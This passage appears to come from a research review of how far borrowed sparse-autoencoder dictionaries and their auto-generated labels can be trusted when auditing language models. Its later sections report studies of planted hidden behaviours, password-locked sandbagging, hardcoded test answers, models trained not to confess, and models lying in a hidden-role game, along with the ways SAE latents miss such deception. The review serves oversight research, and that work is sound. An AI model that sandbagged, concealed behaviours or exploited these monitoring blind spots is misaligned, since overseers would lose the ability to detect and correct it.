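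Agent transcripts are a harder case, because they are long and full of tool calls, file listings and error logs. Length alone seems to be a modest problem. He and colleagues trained their SAEs on passages of at most 1,024 tokens and tested them on 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens. Over the last 1,024 tokens, the error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55. But the test used long documents from a public benchmark, so it is weak evidence about unusual content such as logs. Agent transcripts can also be far longer than 8,192 tokens.

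A latent that works on one kind of text can also fail on another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* found that Gemma 2 latents that track whether a question is answerable worked inconsistently on questions from other domains. *Low resourced languages get jailbroken more*, a LessWrong post, describes a latent that predicted refusals in English but not in Japanese.

### Dictionaries that are too small or split in the wrong places

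Even with suitable text, a dictionary holds a limited number of latents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) showed in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that a small dictionary leaves some things out. It also draws coarser distinctions, with one latent for mathematics where a larger dictionary has separate ones for algebra and geometry.

Leask and colleagues used a method called stitching, which inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent has added information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, which is now included twice. On the small model GPT-2, a latent was usually new if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent direction in the smaller SAE. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and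 0 for directions at right angles.) When they compared an SAE of 1,536 latents with one of 768, 657 of the 1,536, or 43%, had no close match. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3, and the smaller SAE's error was considerably higher on tokens where this latent fired.

These dictionaries are tiny by current standards, but the problem persists at realistic sizes. In Llama Scope, He and colleagues found a latent for Brexit in a 128K dictionary, while the closest match in the 32K dictionary was a general latent for historical movements. Which latents a dictionary contains also depends partly on chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that two 131K dictionaries that differed only in their random seed shared just 30% of their latents.

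An auditor who uses the largest dictionary available can still miss a concept, because larger dictionaries also combine concepts that the auditor would rather keep apart. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine latents can give each combination, such as "blue square", its own latent, so that only one is active. The sparsity penalty favours the nine latents, although they contain no new information and none of them represents blue alone.

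Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents to test whether those directions could be broken down into simpler ones. The second SAE approximated each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones. For example, it broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into directions that included science, fame and Germany. The breakdown is partial, since the simpler directions explained only 55% of the variance. They conclude that no single dictionary width is right for every task and recommend trying several, which an auditor can do with the Gemma suites and Llama Scope.

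Splitting a concept into several latents does little harm if the auditor finds all of them. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a Gemma Scope SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a capital L and another for those that start with a lowercase l, so an auditor who used both could cover the letter. They also found a worse kind of splitting, which they call absorption, where a general latent fails to activate on particular examples of its concept.

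Absorption follows from the sparsity penalty. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction $s$ and the word "short" by a direction $t$, so that the activation on "short" contains $s + t$. An SAE with a latent for each direction fires both and incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. If the "short" latent writes $s + t$ by itself, the reconstruction is just as accurate and the penalty is $\lambda$. Training therefore favors the second solution, in which the "starts with S" latent does not fire on "short". Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect on artificial data with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one concept occurred only alongside another, the latent for the more general concept stopped firing where both were present.

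Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. A latent in one layer-3 SAE fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the model could name that word's first letter. A different latent fired on variants of "short", and its direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. Switching that latent off sharply reduced the model's preference for the right letter, but had no significant effect once they had removed the "starts with S" part from the latent's direction.

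Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The measure used counts only clear cases, where one latent takes over completely, so it probably understates the problem.

First letters make a good test because the right answer is always known, but the mechanism isn't specific to spelling. For example, a general latent for deception could fail to activate whenever the model fakes a test result, if the dictionary has a separate latent for faked test results. An auditor who monitored only the general latent would see it activate on many other lies, and so would have good reason to trust it.

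### Latents that miss their own concept

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports how often latents fail to fire on text that should trigger them, whether because of absorption or for any other reason. For each latent, Tian, Tian and Hu collected 15 snippets of text on which it fired and had a language model write ten new ones like them. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new snippets on which it fires. To check that the new snippets resembled the originals, they showed people 62 that had failed to trigger their latent, next to snippets that had triggered it. People rated 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% for real examples themselves.

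Most latents did well. In a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents, 1,347 of those tested had a clear meaning by an automated score. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new snippets they should have fired on, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. So if an auditor relies on one such latent, there is roughly a 6% chance that it misses at least half of what it should catch. Average sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries, at 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million latents compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65K.

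The true figures may be worse for the latents that matter most in an audit. Tian and colleagues excluded any latent for which they could not find 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and any that often failed to fire after they shortened the surrounding text. Only about a fifth of the latents they sampled from the million-latent SAE passed both filters. A latent for something an agent does once in a long session, after a particular series of events, would probably fail at least one filter.

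In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 SAEs with TopK, which keeps the $k$ highest-scoring latents on each token. They tested whether a latent that fired on a text still fired on a paraphrase. Common latents nearly always did, but the rate for rare latents was 65% with $k$ at 32, 59% at 64 and 50% at 128.

A larger $k$ lets more latents through, but scores are closer together further down the ranking. The last latent admitted and the first excluded had almost equal scores in 54% of cases with $k$ at 128, compared with 10% at 32. When scores are that close, a slight change of wording is enough to swap the two. The latents closest to the cut-off dropped out under paraphrase 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. Reconstruction error fell as $k$ rose, so anyone who chose $k$ by that measure would have picked the least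 reliable setting for rare latents. Huang and colleagues recovered about 9 percentage points by adding a training objective that keeps active latents ranked above their competitors when the wording changes.

In their study, "rare" latents fire on 0.5% to 5% of activations, at least 50 times as often as the one-in-10,000 concept in the calculation above. They left even rarer latents out of the averages because there were too few examples of them.

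The two studies disagree about which settings are best. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell with width and rose with the number of active latents, but Huang and colleagues found that width had almost no effect and that more active latents were harmful. They may disagree because they studied different latents in very different SAEs. The results of Tian and colleagues are the better guide for the Gemma suites because they tested Gemma Scope itself, which uses JumpReLU rather than TopK.

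### An open-weight agent that someone has fine-tuned

People who run an open-weight agent may fine-tune it on their own tasks or download a copy someone else has fine-tuned. No published suite was made for such a copy. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) measured what happens when the original model's SAEs are used on a fine-tuned one. Chopra fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks separately, ran the same test examples through the model before and after, and used Gemma Scope 2 to read the activations both times.

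After training on only 50 examples of tool calling, the model's activations late in the network had a cosine similarity of 0.976 with the originals, but the similarity between the latent outputs was 0.873. After 2,000 examples of a logical reasoning task, the figures were 0.960 and 0.557. Earlier layers changed less. These results mean an auditor can't infer from near-identical activations that the latents will behave as before. The SAE may still have been working, since a small shift in an activation can push many latents across their thresholds, and some of the changes presumably reflect what the model had learned.

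If the original weights are still available, comparing the original and fine-tuned models on the same transcripts is an easy way to get leads. Latents that fire much more or less in the fine-tuned model suggest what to test in the agent's behaviour. The comparison is much weaker as evidence that the fine-tuning added nothing harmful. If the new behaviour uses a direction that the old dictionary lacks, that direction ends up in the reconstruction error, and searching the labels will not find it. This problem is worse for a fine-tuned 9B Qwen model than for Chopra's Gemma, because the published Qwen SAEs are for the base model.

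The owner could instead update the SAE, as Kissane and colleagues did with Mistral. They used 5 million tokens, which is equivalent to about 250 agent transcripts of 20,000 tokens each. A busy agent could produce that many fairly quickly. But better average scores after the update would not prove that the SAE had become more useful. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs for fine-tuned models had much lower reconstruction error than SAEs for the base model, but the base-model SAEs were far better at detecting AI-written text. The SAE can also learn only about what is in the transcripts. Five million tokens would include 500 examples of something that happens on one token in 10,000, but no examples of a hidden behaviour whose trigger never came up.

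## How latents get their labels, and how far the labels can be trusted

A dictionary can have 262,000 latents, too many to read through, so auditors usually search the labels instead. If a label is wrong, they can miss a latent even though it fires exactly when it should. Different people often train the SAE and write the labels, so an auditor may be relying on two outside parties.

### From passages to a label and a score

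To label the latents, someone runs the model and its SAE over a large collection of documents and saves passages in which each latent fired. A language model, called the explainer, reads the passages and writes a short description of what they have in common. A scorer, which can be the same model or a different one, then gets the description and some new passages and predicts which of them make the latent fire.

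For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues showed the explainer passages where a latent fired and passages where it did not. They then gave a model its explanation and a shuffled list of both kinds of passage, and asked the model to pick out the ones where the latent fired. Frequently firing latents scored slightly lower than rarely firing ones, and the SAE's width and L0 made little difference. McDougall and colleagues don't name the explainer, and they plot the scores only for the 1B base model.

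The difficulty of this test depends on the passages where the latent doesn't fire. Suppose a latent fires only on the names of solvents, but the explainer labels it "chemistry". If the passages where it doesn't fire come from random web text, hardly any will mention chemistry, so the scorer will get nearly everything right and the label will look excellent. Using passages about other parts of chemistry instead would expose the mistake.

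### Who wrote the labels on Neuronpedia

Most people read latent labels on Neuronpedia. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created the site, and its funders include Anthropic and Open Philanthropy. In November 2026, users could search more than 50 million latents and other vectors there, including those from both Gemma Scope suites, Qwen-Scope and Llama Scope.

Labels can be released later than the SAEs they describe. In late January, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that the Gemma Scope 2 weights were final but the site was still uploading labels for some models. The scores in DeepMind's paper therefore don't show how good any particular label on the site is.

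Language models write most of the labels on Neuronpedia, at the request of the site's bot or a user. One latent in Gemma 2 9B has three labels. The bot got one from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and two users got the others from Anthropic's Claude models. All three labels describe explanatory phrases, but only the bot's mentions science.

A latent in Gemma 2 2B has three different labels. GPT-4o mini labeled it as statements about the limits and explanations of scientific models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote "phrases introducing explanations", and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote only that the word "explain" follows. An auditor searching for latents about science would find this one only through GPT-4o mini's label.

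Neuronpedia also chooses the text that the labels are based on. For one Gemma Scope dictionary, the Neuronpedia page lists the Pile as the dataset, whereas DeepMind trained the SAE on its own unpublished mixture. One advantage of the Pile is that anyone can inspect it. But a latent that learned to detect something common in DeepMind's text and rare in the Pile may get a label based on a handful of odd passages.

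Auditors can start a search without labels by entering a piece of text into Neuronpedia, which lists the latents that fire on it most strongly. They still need labels or example passages to interpret the results, but a bad label can't keep a latent off the list.

### Labels that are wrong in predictable ways

Some labels are too broad. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool for checking labels and asked three interpretability researchers to try it on a Gemma Scope dictionary of 16,384 latents. One found a latent that fired on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently never on "state", which had its own latent. This looks like the absorption that Chanin and colleagues found with "short". The obvious label, "words starting with 'sta'", would be wrong about one of the most common words it covers. The researcher noticed this only because the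 tool displayed the two latents side by side.

A label can also describe only a latent's strongest activations. Suppose a latent fires at strength 40 on commands that delete files, and at 5 to 15 on any talk of tidying up. An explainer given the top ten passages will label the latent "file deletion commands". An auditor who sees it fire at 8 may then conclude that the agent was considering deleting something, when it was only discussing how to organise a folder. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* labelling method is open to this error because it shows the explainer 24 tokens around the latent's maximum activation.

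The third common error is to describe what triggers a latent but not how it affects the output. On Neuronpedia, one Gemma 2 2B latent is labelled "Isolation and individualism". It responds to the word "alone", but when Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) amplified it in *From Input to Output*, the model became more likely to produce "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel". The label would therefore mislead someone who amplified this latent to make the model write about solitude.

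Liu and colleagues compared the triggers and effects of 215 Gemma Scope latents for which they had good descriptions of both. The two differed in meaning in 70.7% of cases. That figure overstates the problem for most audits, because many of the differences are small. A latent that fires on trucks and promotes "freight" counts as a mismatch, but the label "trucks" would mislead few people. In 7% of cases, Liu and colleagues could not establish any connection. One latent fires on "progress" and promotes British usages such as "whilst".

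Some of Neuronpedia's newer methods are meant to describe both what activates a latent and how the latent affects the model's output. For example, *np_token-act-pair-logits* also gives the explainer the tokens that the latent promotes most. The label is still one short phrase, so a reader can't tell which part describes the trigger and which the effect.

### Why the scores don't settle it

An auditor might avoid these problems by ignoring labels with low scores, but only if the scores are stable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested this stability using SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, aiming for about 250 active latents in each experiment. They changed one part of the labelling procedure at a time and checked whether the same latents kept getting high scores.

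Van der Ben and colleagues used four kinds of score. "Detection" is essentially the test used for Gemma Scope 2, and it was the most stable overall. The table gives its reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. A value of 1 means each latent always gets the same score, and they treat anything below 0.5 as poor.

| What changed | Versions compared | Reliability, Pythia | Reliability, Apertus |
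|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 4 (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia, GitHub code) | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random draw of passages | 5 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Explainer | 2 (Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini) | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the explanation | 3 paraphrases | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The choice of passages mattered far more than the choice of explainer. Some sensitivity to the source of the text is legitimate, since a latent for Python code will look different on Wikipedia, but sensitivity to the random draw is not. For "simulation", in which the scorer predicts how strongly a latent fires, the draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance on Pythia, while differences between three SAE designs accounted for less than 7%. SAE design accounted for at most 11% of the variance in any score. That maximum was for detection on Apertus, where the source of the text accounted for 50%.

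Averages over many latents changed much less, with mean detection scores on Pythia staying between 0.66 and 0.69 across the four sources of text. But for three of the four kinds of score, the top ten latents on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as two random lists would. Two random lists of ten from 250 latents share fewer than one on average.

Small samples probably explain much of this. Each detection score came from only 10 firing and 10 silent passages, which alone produces an error of roughly 0.1 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. With 50 of each, the error would be about half as large. The labels stayed similar in meaning across conditions even when their scores changed a lot, so they may be more stable than the scores. An auditor can use an average score to judge a dictionary's labels as a whole, but a single latent's score is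 too noisy to justify keeping or discarding that latent.

Scores can also be wrong in the same direction every time. In the study by Kim and colleagues, some latents fired on passages with nothing in common, so no label could be right. Score cut-offs alone passed 58% of these latents as well explained and caught only 10%, while the researchers who read the passages caught 67% to 87%. The cut-off was 0.35, below the 0.5 that guessing would score, so a stricter one would presumably have done better.

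Based on the three researchers' sessions, an estimated 45% to 51% of latents were well explained. Most of the rest had no coherent pattern, so the dictionary was at fault rather than the explainer. These estimates are rough because each researcher judged only about 100 latents, and a classifier that was not very accurate extended those judgments to the other 16,000. One researcher read the suggested explanations before the passages and later had to reverse three decisions as a result, so anyone checking labels should read the passages first.

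### Judging a latent without its label

A low score can mean that the explainer did badly or that the latent has no clear meaning. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) separates the two by testing latents without explanations. A person or a language model reads five short passages, four that activate the latent at similar strength and one that doesn't activate it, and must pick the odd one out. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

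Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 latents from SAEs for a very small model, SmolLM2 135M. They were right 65% of the time overall, and 78% of the time on passages where the latents fired most strongly. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked the latents much as they did, with a correlation of 0.84, so an auditor could leave most of this work to a model. Paulo and Belrose also tried a version that uses less compute by comparing passages with a small text-embedding model, but its correlation with the human results was only 0.48.

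A variant of the test supports the worry that labels built from the strongest activations may not fit weak ones. Paulo and Belrose used five passages, four that activated the latent very strongly and one that activated it very weakly. Llama 3.1 70B identified the weak one 51% of the time. If weak and strong activations meant the same thing, it should have done so only by chance, about 20% of the time.

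The odd-one-out test shows whether a latent has a recognisable pattern, but it doesn't produce a label to search for. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, get a description from the weights alone, without any passages or explainer. They take the direction $d_i$ that a latent writes and apply the step the model itself uses to turn the residual stream into predictions:

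$$s_i = W_U^{\top}\,\text{norm}(d_i).$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and "norm" is the rescaling that comes just before it. The tokens with the highest scores in $s_i$ are the ones the latent makes the model more likely to output. For one latent in Gemma 2 9B, they include "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen". A similar calculation with the encoder and the model's input vectors gives the tokens that switch a latent on.

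To check the method, Liu and Deng switched off latents whose top tokens formed a coherent group, and comparable latents whose top tokens did not. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, switching off the latent with the coherent group changed the score of its top token more than switching off the comparable latent did.

Only about a quarter of the latents in the Gemma 2 dictionaries had a coherent group of output tokens. The exact share depends on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose, but many latents clearly do something else. Some affect attention in the next layer, by changing which earlier tokens a token attends to or how much later tokens attend to it. A label based on passages does not show these effects.

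The method appeals to auditors because it requires only the model and the SAE. It works best for latents tied to particular words. A latent for hiding a mistake from the user might well have no typical words.

### Relabelling a dictionary

An auditor who doesn't trust the published labels can write new ones. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) notes that researchers at Anthropic treat automatic labels only as hypotheses, and an auditor should treat the new labels the same way.

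*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a careful labeling procedure that uses only open models. The procedure uses one set of articles to write explanations and a separate set to test them, each with about 500,000 tokens. The explainer model receives up to ten of the passages that activate the latent most strongly, plus five from each quarter of the range of activation strengths. The test uses up to 50 passages from across that range where the latent fires, 50 random passages where it is silent, and up to 50 harder ones where it is silent but a similar latent fires. A Qwen model and a Mistral model each write explanations and test the other's.

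An auditor can replace the articles with an agent's own transcripts. About 25 transcripts of 20,000 tokens each would make one set, but a latent that fires on one token in a million would probably have no examples in it. Liu and colleagues look for triggers missing from a collection of text by inserting every token in the vocabulary into a short template such as "The …" and recording which ones make the latent fire. This method can find a word that triggers a latent, but not a situation that takes pages to develop.

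The cost depends mostly on how much text the models have to process. Explaining and testing one latent by the procedure above takes about 6,000 tokens when passages are 32 tokens long. Liu and colleagues' agent, which runs its own experiments on a latent and revises its description, uses far more. The table compares the options at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, which is more than small open models cost and less than the strongest commercial ones do. The last row uses the $70 an hour that Kim and colleagues paid.

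| Method | Work per latent | All 262K latents | 200 shortlisted latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One explanation, tested once | 6,000 tokens | $1,600 | $1 |
| Liu and colleagues' agent | 758,000 tokens | $200,000 | $150 |
| Claude Code, with no budget limit | 13.3 million tokens | $3.5 million | $2,700 |
| A human expert checking labels | about 1 minute | $300,000 | $230 |

The simple method's cost is in line with a July 2024 estimate from EleutherAI, which put the cost of explaining 1.5 million latents at $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That is about $230 or $1,500 for 262K latents. A user with a suitable graphics card could run an open model instead and pay only for electricity, but the run would take a few days. It makes sense to relabel the whole dictionary cheaply, search the new labels, and have the agent or the expert examine the latents that the search finds.

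Relabelling latents removes errors caused by someone else's choice of text and explainer. Using passages from the full range of activation strengths addresses the problem of labels based only on the strongest activations, and including the harder passages that don't activate the latent reveals many labels that are too broad. Repeating the test on several random samples shows how far to trust a score. Using two models is a weaker safeguard, since both may misread a passage in the same way.

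New labels can't fix flaws in the dictionary. If a latent fires on unrelated passages, a second explainer will only produce another wrong label, so it helps to run the odd-one-out test before relabeling. Labels written only from passages also leave out the latent's effect on the model's output. To find that effect, the auditor has to turn the latent up or down and read what the model writes.

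## What happened when audits used dictionaries made by someone else

Several groups have audited language models with SAEs they downloaded. Some first planted a behaviour in a copy of a model so they could check whether the auditor found it. Others examined released models, where nobody knows the right answer in advance but the findings concern models people use. Published SAEs produced some good leads in both settings, but other tools usually did better when researchers compared them.

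### Finding planted behaviours

The largest comparison is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Meta's chat model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing the model, and then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. This produced 56 models. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, investigated each one 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

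Goodfire had made the SAE and its labels for the unmodified Llama. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 50 fixed prompts through each modified model and took the 50 most active latents at layer 50 for every token. They then had another model discard latents about syntax, along with any token whose latents had no common theme. The agent received the remaining list. It could also chat with the modified model, but it couldn't choose which text the SAE was applied to.

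With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. SAEs added little for any of the four kinds of model. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0% without looking inside the model at all. It had a second language model write up to 100 openings of texts, which the target then continued with no chat formatting. (The project's March 2026 summary puts the chat-only rate at about 37%, but that was before the team corrected faulty training data, retrained the affected models and reran the experiments.)

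The SAE did help with one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation. On a model that had learned it from documents, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The list of latents included some for AI governance and regulation, so the agent kept asking about AI policy until the model showed the bias. But with each of three other tools, the agent found the same behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

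In another case, the agent failed to follow up on a good lead from the SAE. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the test cases. Its active latents included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never tested for hardcoding. A more capable investigator might learn more from the same dictionary.

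An investigator could have learned little from the sparse autoencoder results about behaviours that the 50 prompts didn't trigger. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools that use the model's internals helped the agent find this. Having the model write the user's side of conversations worked, because it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this method, the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

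In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) had more success with SAEs on simpler secrets. They chose the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B because published SAEs already existed for both, and fine-tuned copies to keep a secret. One model gave hints about a word it would never say. Another behaved as though it knew the user's gender but denied knowing it. The third followed instructions written in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits, without revealing them. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret from a single exchange plus the output of one tool.

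To decide which latents to show the auditor, Cywiński and colleagues multiplied each latent's average activation $\bar{a}$ on the chosen tokens by a factor that favours rare latents:

$$\text{score} = \bar{a} \cdot \log\frac{1}{d},$$

where $d$ is how often the latent fires across a large body of text. With natural logarithms, a latent that fires on half of all tokens and has an average activation of 10 scores about 7. One that fires on one token in 10,000 scores about 18 with an average activation of only 2. Without this correction, latents that fire on almost everything would fill the list.

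On ordinary prompts, information from the SAEs raised the auditor's success rate in most settings. Cywiński and colleagues repeated the procedure on the original models, which had no secret. There, the SAE information didn't help the auditor, except slightly with Base64, which the original Llama could already partly decode. So the SAEs had detected something that the fine-tuning added, even though their developers had never seen the fine-tuned models.

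The SAEs were less useful when the prompt asked for the secret directly. A model can refuse such a question without using the secret, so its activations may contain no trace of it. The best method was to write the first few words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. This exposed the gender and the coded instruction more than 90% of the time.

Planted behaviours can also make SAEs look better than they would be in a real audit. In an earlier draft of the same study, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of the models without mixing in unrelated conversations. The secret word then affected the activations so widely that tools reading them were unrealistically effective. The final version used ten unrelated examples for every one that taught the secret. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their 56 models, since a behaviour trained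 in deliberately may be easier to find than one that emerges gradually during ordinary training.

Both projects build on a blind game that Marks and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, cite the game as a success for interpretability because the teams with interpretability tools did much better than the team denied access to data. But that comparison mixes the effects of the tools and the data. An auditor also can't infer from the number of winning teams how much an SAE contributed, let alone a borrowed one.

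### Looking for a model that underperforms on purpose

Sandbagging is when a model hides its abilities during testing, which could lead a developer to release it with too few safeguards. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging. A red team from the UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation FAR.AI prepared five models, two of which did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could give any of the five unusual behaviours to confuse the auditors. The blue team, which didn't know how the models had been trained, spent 160 person-hours on them and classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

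The blue team never tried SAEs, because training them for each model would have taken too much time and effort. But both sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, were fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, so Goodfire's SAE could be used on them without any training. Taylor and colleagues applied it after the game, when they already knew the answers.

Some of the latents looked suspicious. Latents with labels about programming errors, hedging and refusal were among the most active on the tests. They tended to appear more in Cedar and Oak than in the original Llama, where more of the top latents concerned step-by-step mathematics and logic. The activation of latent 17006, labeled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information", rose more from ordinary chat to the tests in Cedar than in the original Llama or in Cedar with the password.

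Taylor and colleagues nevertheless treat this as weak evidence. Latent 17006 was not among the most active, so an auditor who didn't already suspect it could easily have missed it. Its activation in Cedar wasn't high in absolute terms, and the rise during tests stood out only after they corrected for lower-than-expected activation on ordinary chat. Across tests, its activation was only loosely related to the amount of sandbagging. They also needed the original Llama or the password to see the pattern, and the blue team had neither.

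Auditors could also have wrongly concluded that the unmodified Llama was sandbagging. Its most active latent during the tests was one for explaining why the assistant can't fulfil an unethical request, although Llama refused nothing. Taylor and colleagues had no fine-tuned copy of the same Llama in the game that wasn't sandbagging, so they couldn't estimate how often such false alarms would occur. They also didn't raise or lower any of the suspicious latents to see whether test scores changed, which would have been stronger evidence. They remained "largely divided" on whether SAEs would have helped the blue team.

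The exercise does show one advantage of a borrowed dictionary. The blue team could look up latent 17006 in both Cedar and Oak because it used one SAE made for their common ancestor. Taylor and colleagues point out that latents from SAEs trained on different models generally can't be compared, so the team could not simply have done this if it had trained a new SAE for each model.

### Auditing models that people already use

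The most convincing audit of a released model with a published SAE suite is Ahsan and Wallace's *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025). It examines the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B using Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 latents each, which Google DeepMind had trained on the base models.

Ahsan and Wallace began with the labels on Neuronpedia and found that many didn't suit hospital notes. A latent labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" fired on heart valve replacements. Another, labelled as being about highway development, fired on words such as "bypass" and tracked blood flow and access to blood vessels. These labels probably described general text well enough, but someone searching them for surgery would have missed both latents. Ahsan and Wallace then had Llama 3.1 70B write new labels from hospital discharge notes.

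To find latents related to race, the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether a patient was Black or white from the latents in each note. The most predictive latent in each model was one for African-American identity. By itself, it scored 0.63 in the 2B model and 0.72 in the 9B model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race, so the latent must have been responding to other things. Some were medically reasonable, such as conditions more common among Black patients, but it also fired on cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

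Ahsan and Wallace then tested whether the latent affected what the models wrote. They amplified it while asking each model, for 500 summaries of hospital stays, whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the 2B model and 80 in the 9B model. Amplifying a latent for white identity lowered the share by 1 point in the 2B model and raised it by 9 in the 9B model. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race, so an auditor who read only the explanations would have missed the effect.

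Ahsan and Wallace chose how strongly to amplify the latent partly by how many "yes" answers it produced on a separate set of patients, so the size of the effect shows how much the latent can change answers when strongly amplified. It doesn't measure how much race influences the models' ordinary answers. The contrast with the latent for white identity is more informative, and it makes a general disturbance from the SAE an unlikely explanation for the effect.

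The same latent was less useful for fixing the problem. When the 2B model invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of them were Black. Switching the latent off reduced that share to 46%, compared with 64% when the prompt told the model to avoid stereotypes. But on more realistic tasks that used actual patient notes, switching it off did not reliably reduce bias.

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, got a much worse result by relying on labels. They adapted a party game in which one player must hide which side they are on. They gave each model a made-up history of the game, told it that it was the secret leader, and asked it directly which side it was on. All 38 models lied at least once.

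In Gemma Scope, latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" did not activate during most of the lies. Only one of the expected latents, for secrecy in interactions, activated reliably. This may be because the labels describe what a passage is about, so a latent can activate on a news story about fraud without activating when the model itself says something false.

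DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying, using Goodfire's SAE and its online controls. They adjusted more than 100 latents with labels related to deception, and the model kept lying. The same controls could stop it from mentioning bananas, so they worked for some concepts. The tests were small, with 2 to 30 games per model in the published results, and DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Still, the results are a good reason to reconsider any plan to monitor a model with these latents.

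An analysis without labels was more successful. Llama received 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information, and the overall pattern of latents separated responses in which it traded from those in which it refused. But the latents that differed most in Goodfire's 8B SAE were for financial transactions, securities regulation, trading code and quantity fields in structured data. A response that carries out a trade would involve those subjects whether or not the trade was dishonest. The result therefore shows that the SAE could recognise trading, but not that it could detect deception.

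Selecting latents by statistics has the same weakness in *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026), a weekend hackathon project. DeLeeuw wanted to know whether a model that refuses a dangerous biology question is also refusing internally. The method groups latents into five categories, such as refusal and hazardous content, and scores how far their activity differs from what the model's reply would suggest. DeLeeuw chose the latents by how differently they fired on hazardous and harmless prompts, but when looked up on Neuronpedia, many turned out to represent general technical and governance vocabulary. With Gemma Scope on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the score was higher for hazardous questions than for harmless ones, but the order reversed on prompts with a different framing, so an auditor could not base a conclusion on it.

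A latent's label can fit a behaviour perfectly even when the latent has no effect on it. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a study of failures by AI agents, used Gemma Scope to look for what makes a model ask a question. The latents labelled "user choices" and "unclear or undetermined" had no effect on the behaviour, though they seemed like obvious candidates. The latents that did affect it helped produce the first word of the reply. The study rightly presents Neuronpedia's labels "as color rather than evidence".

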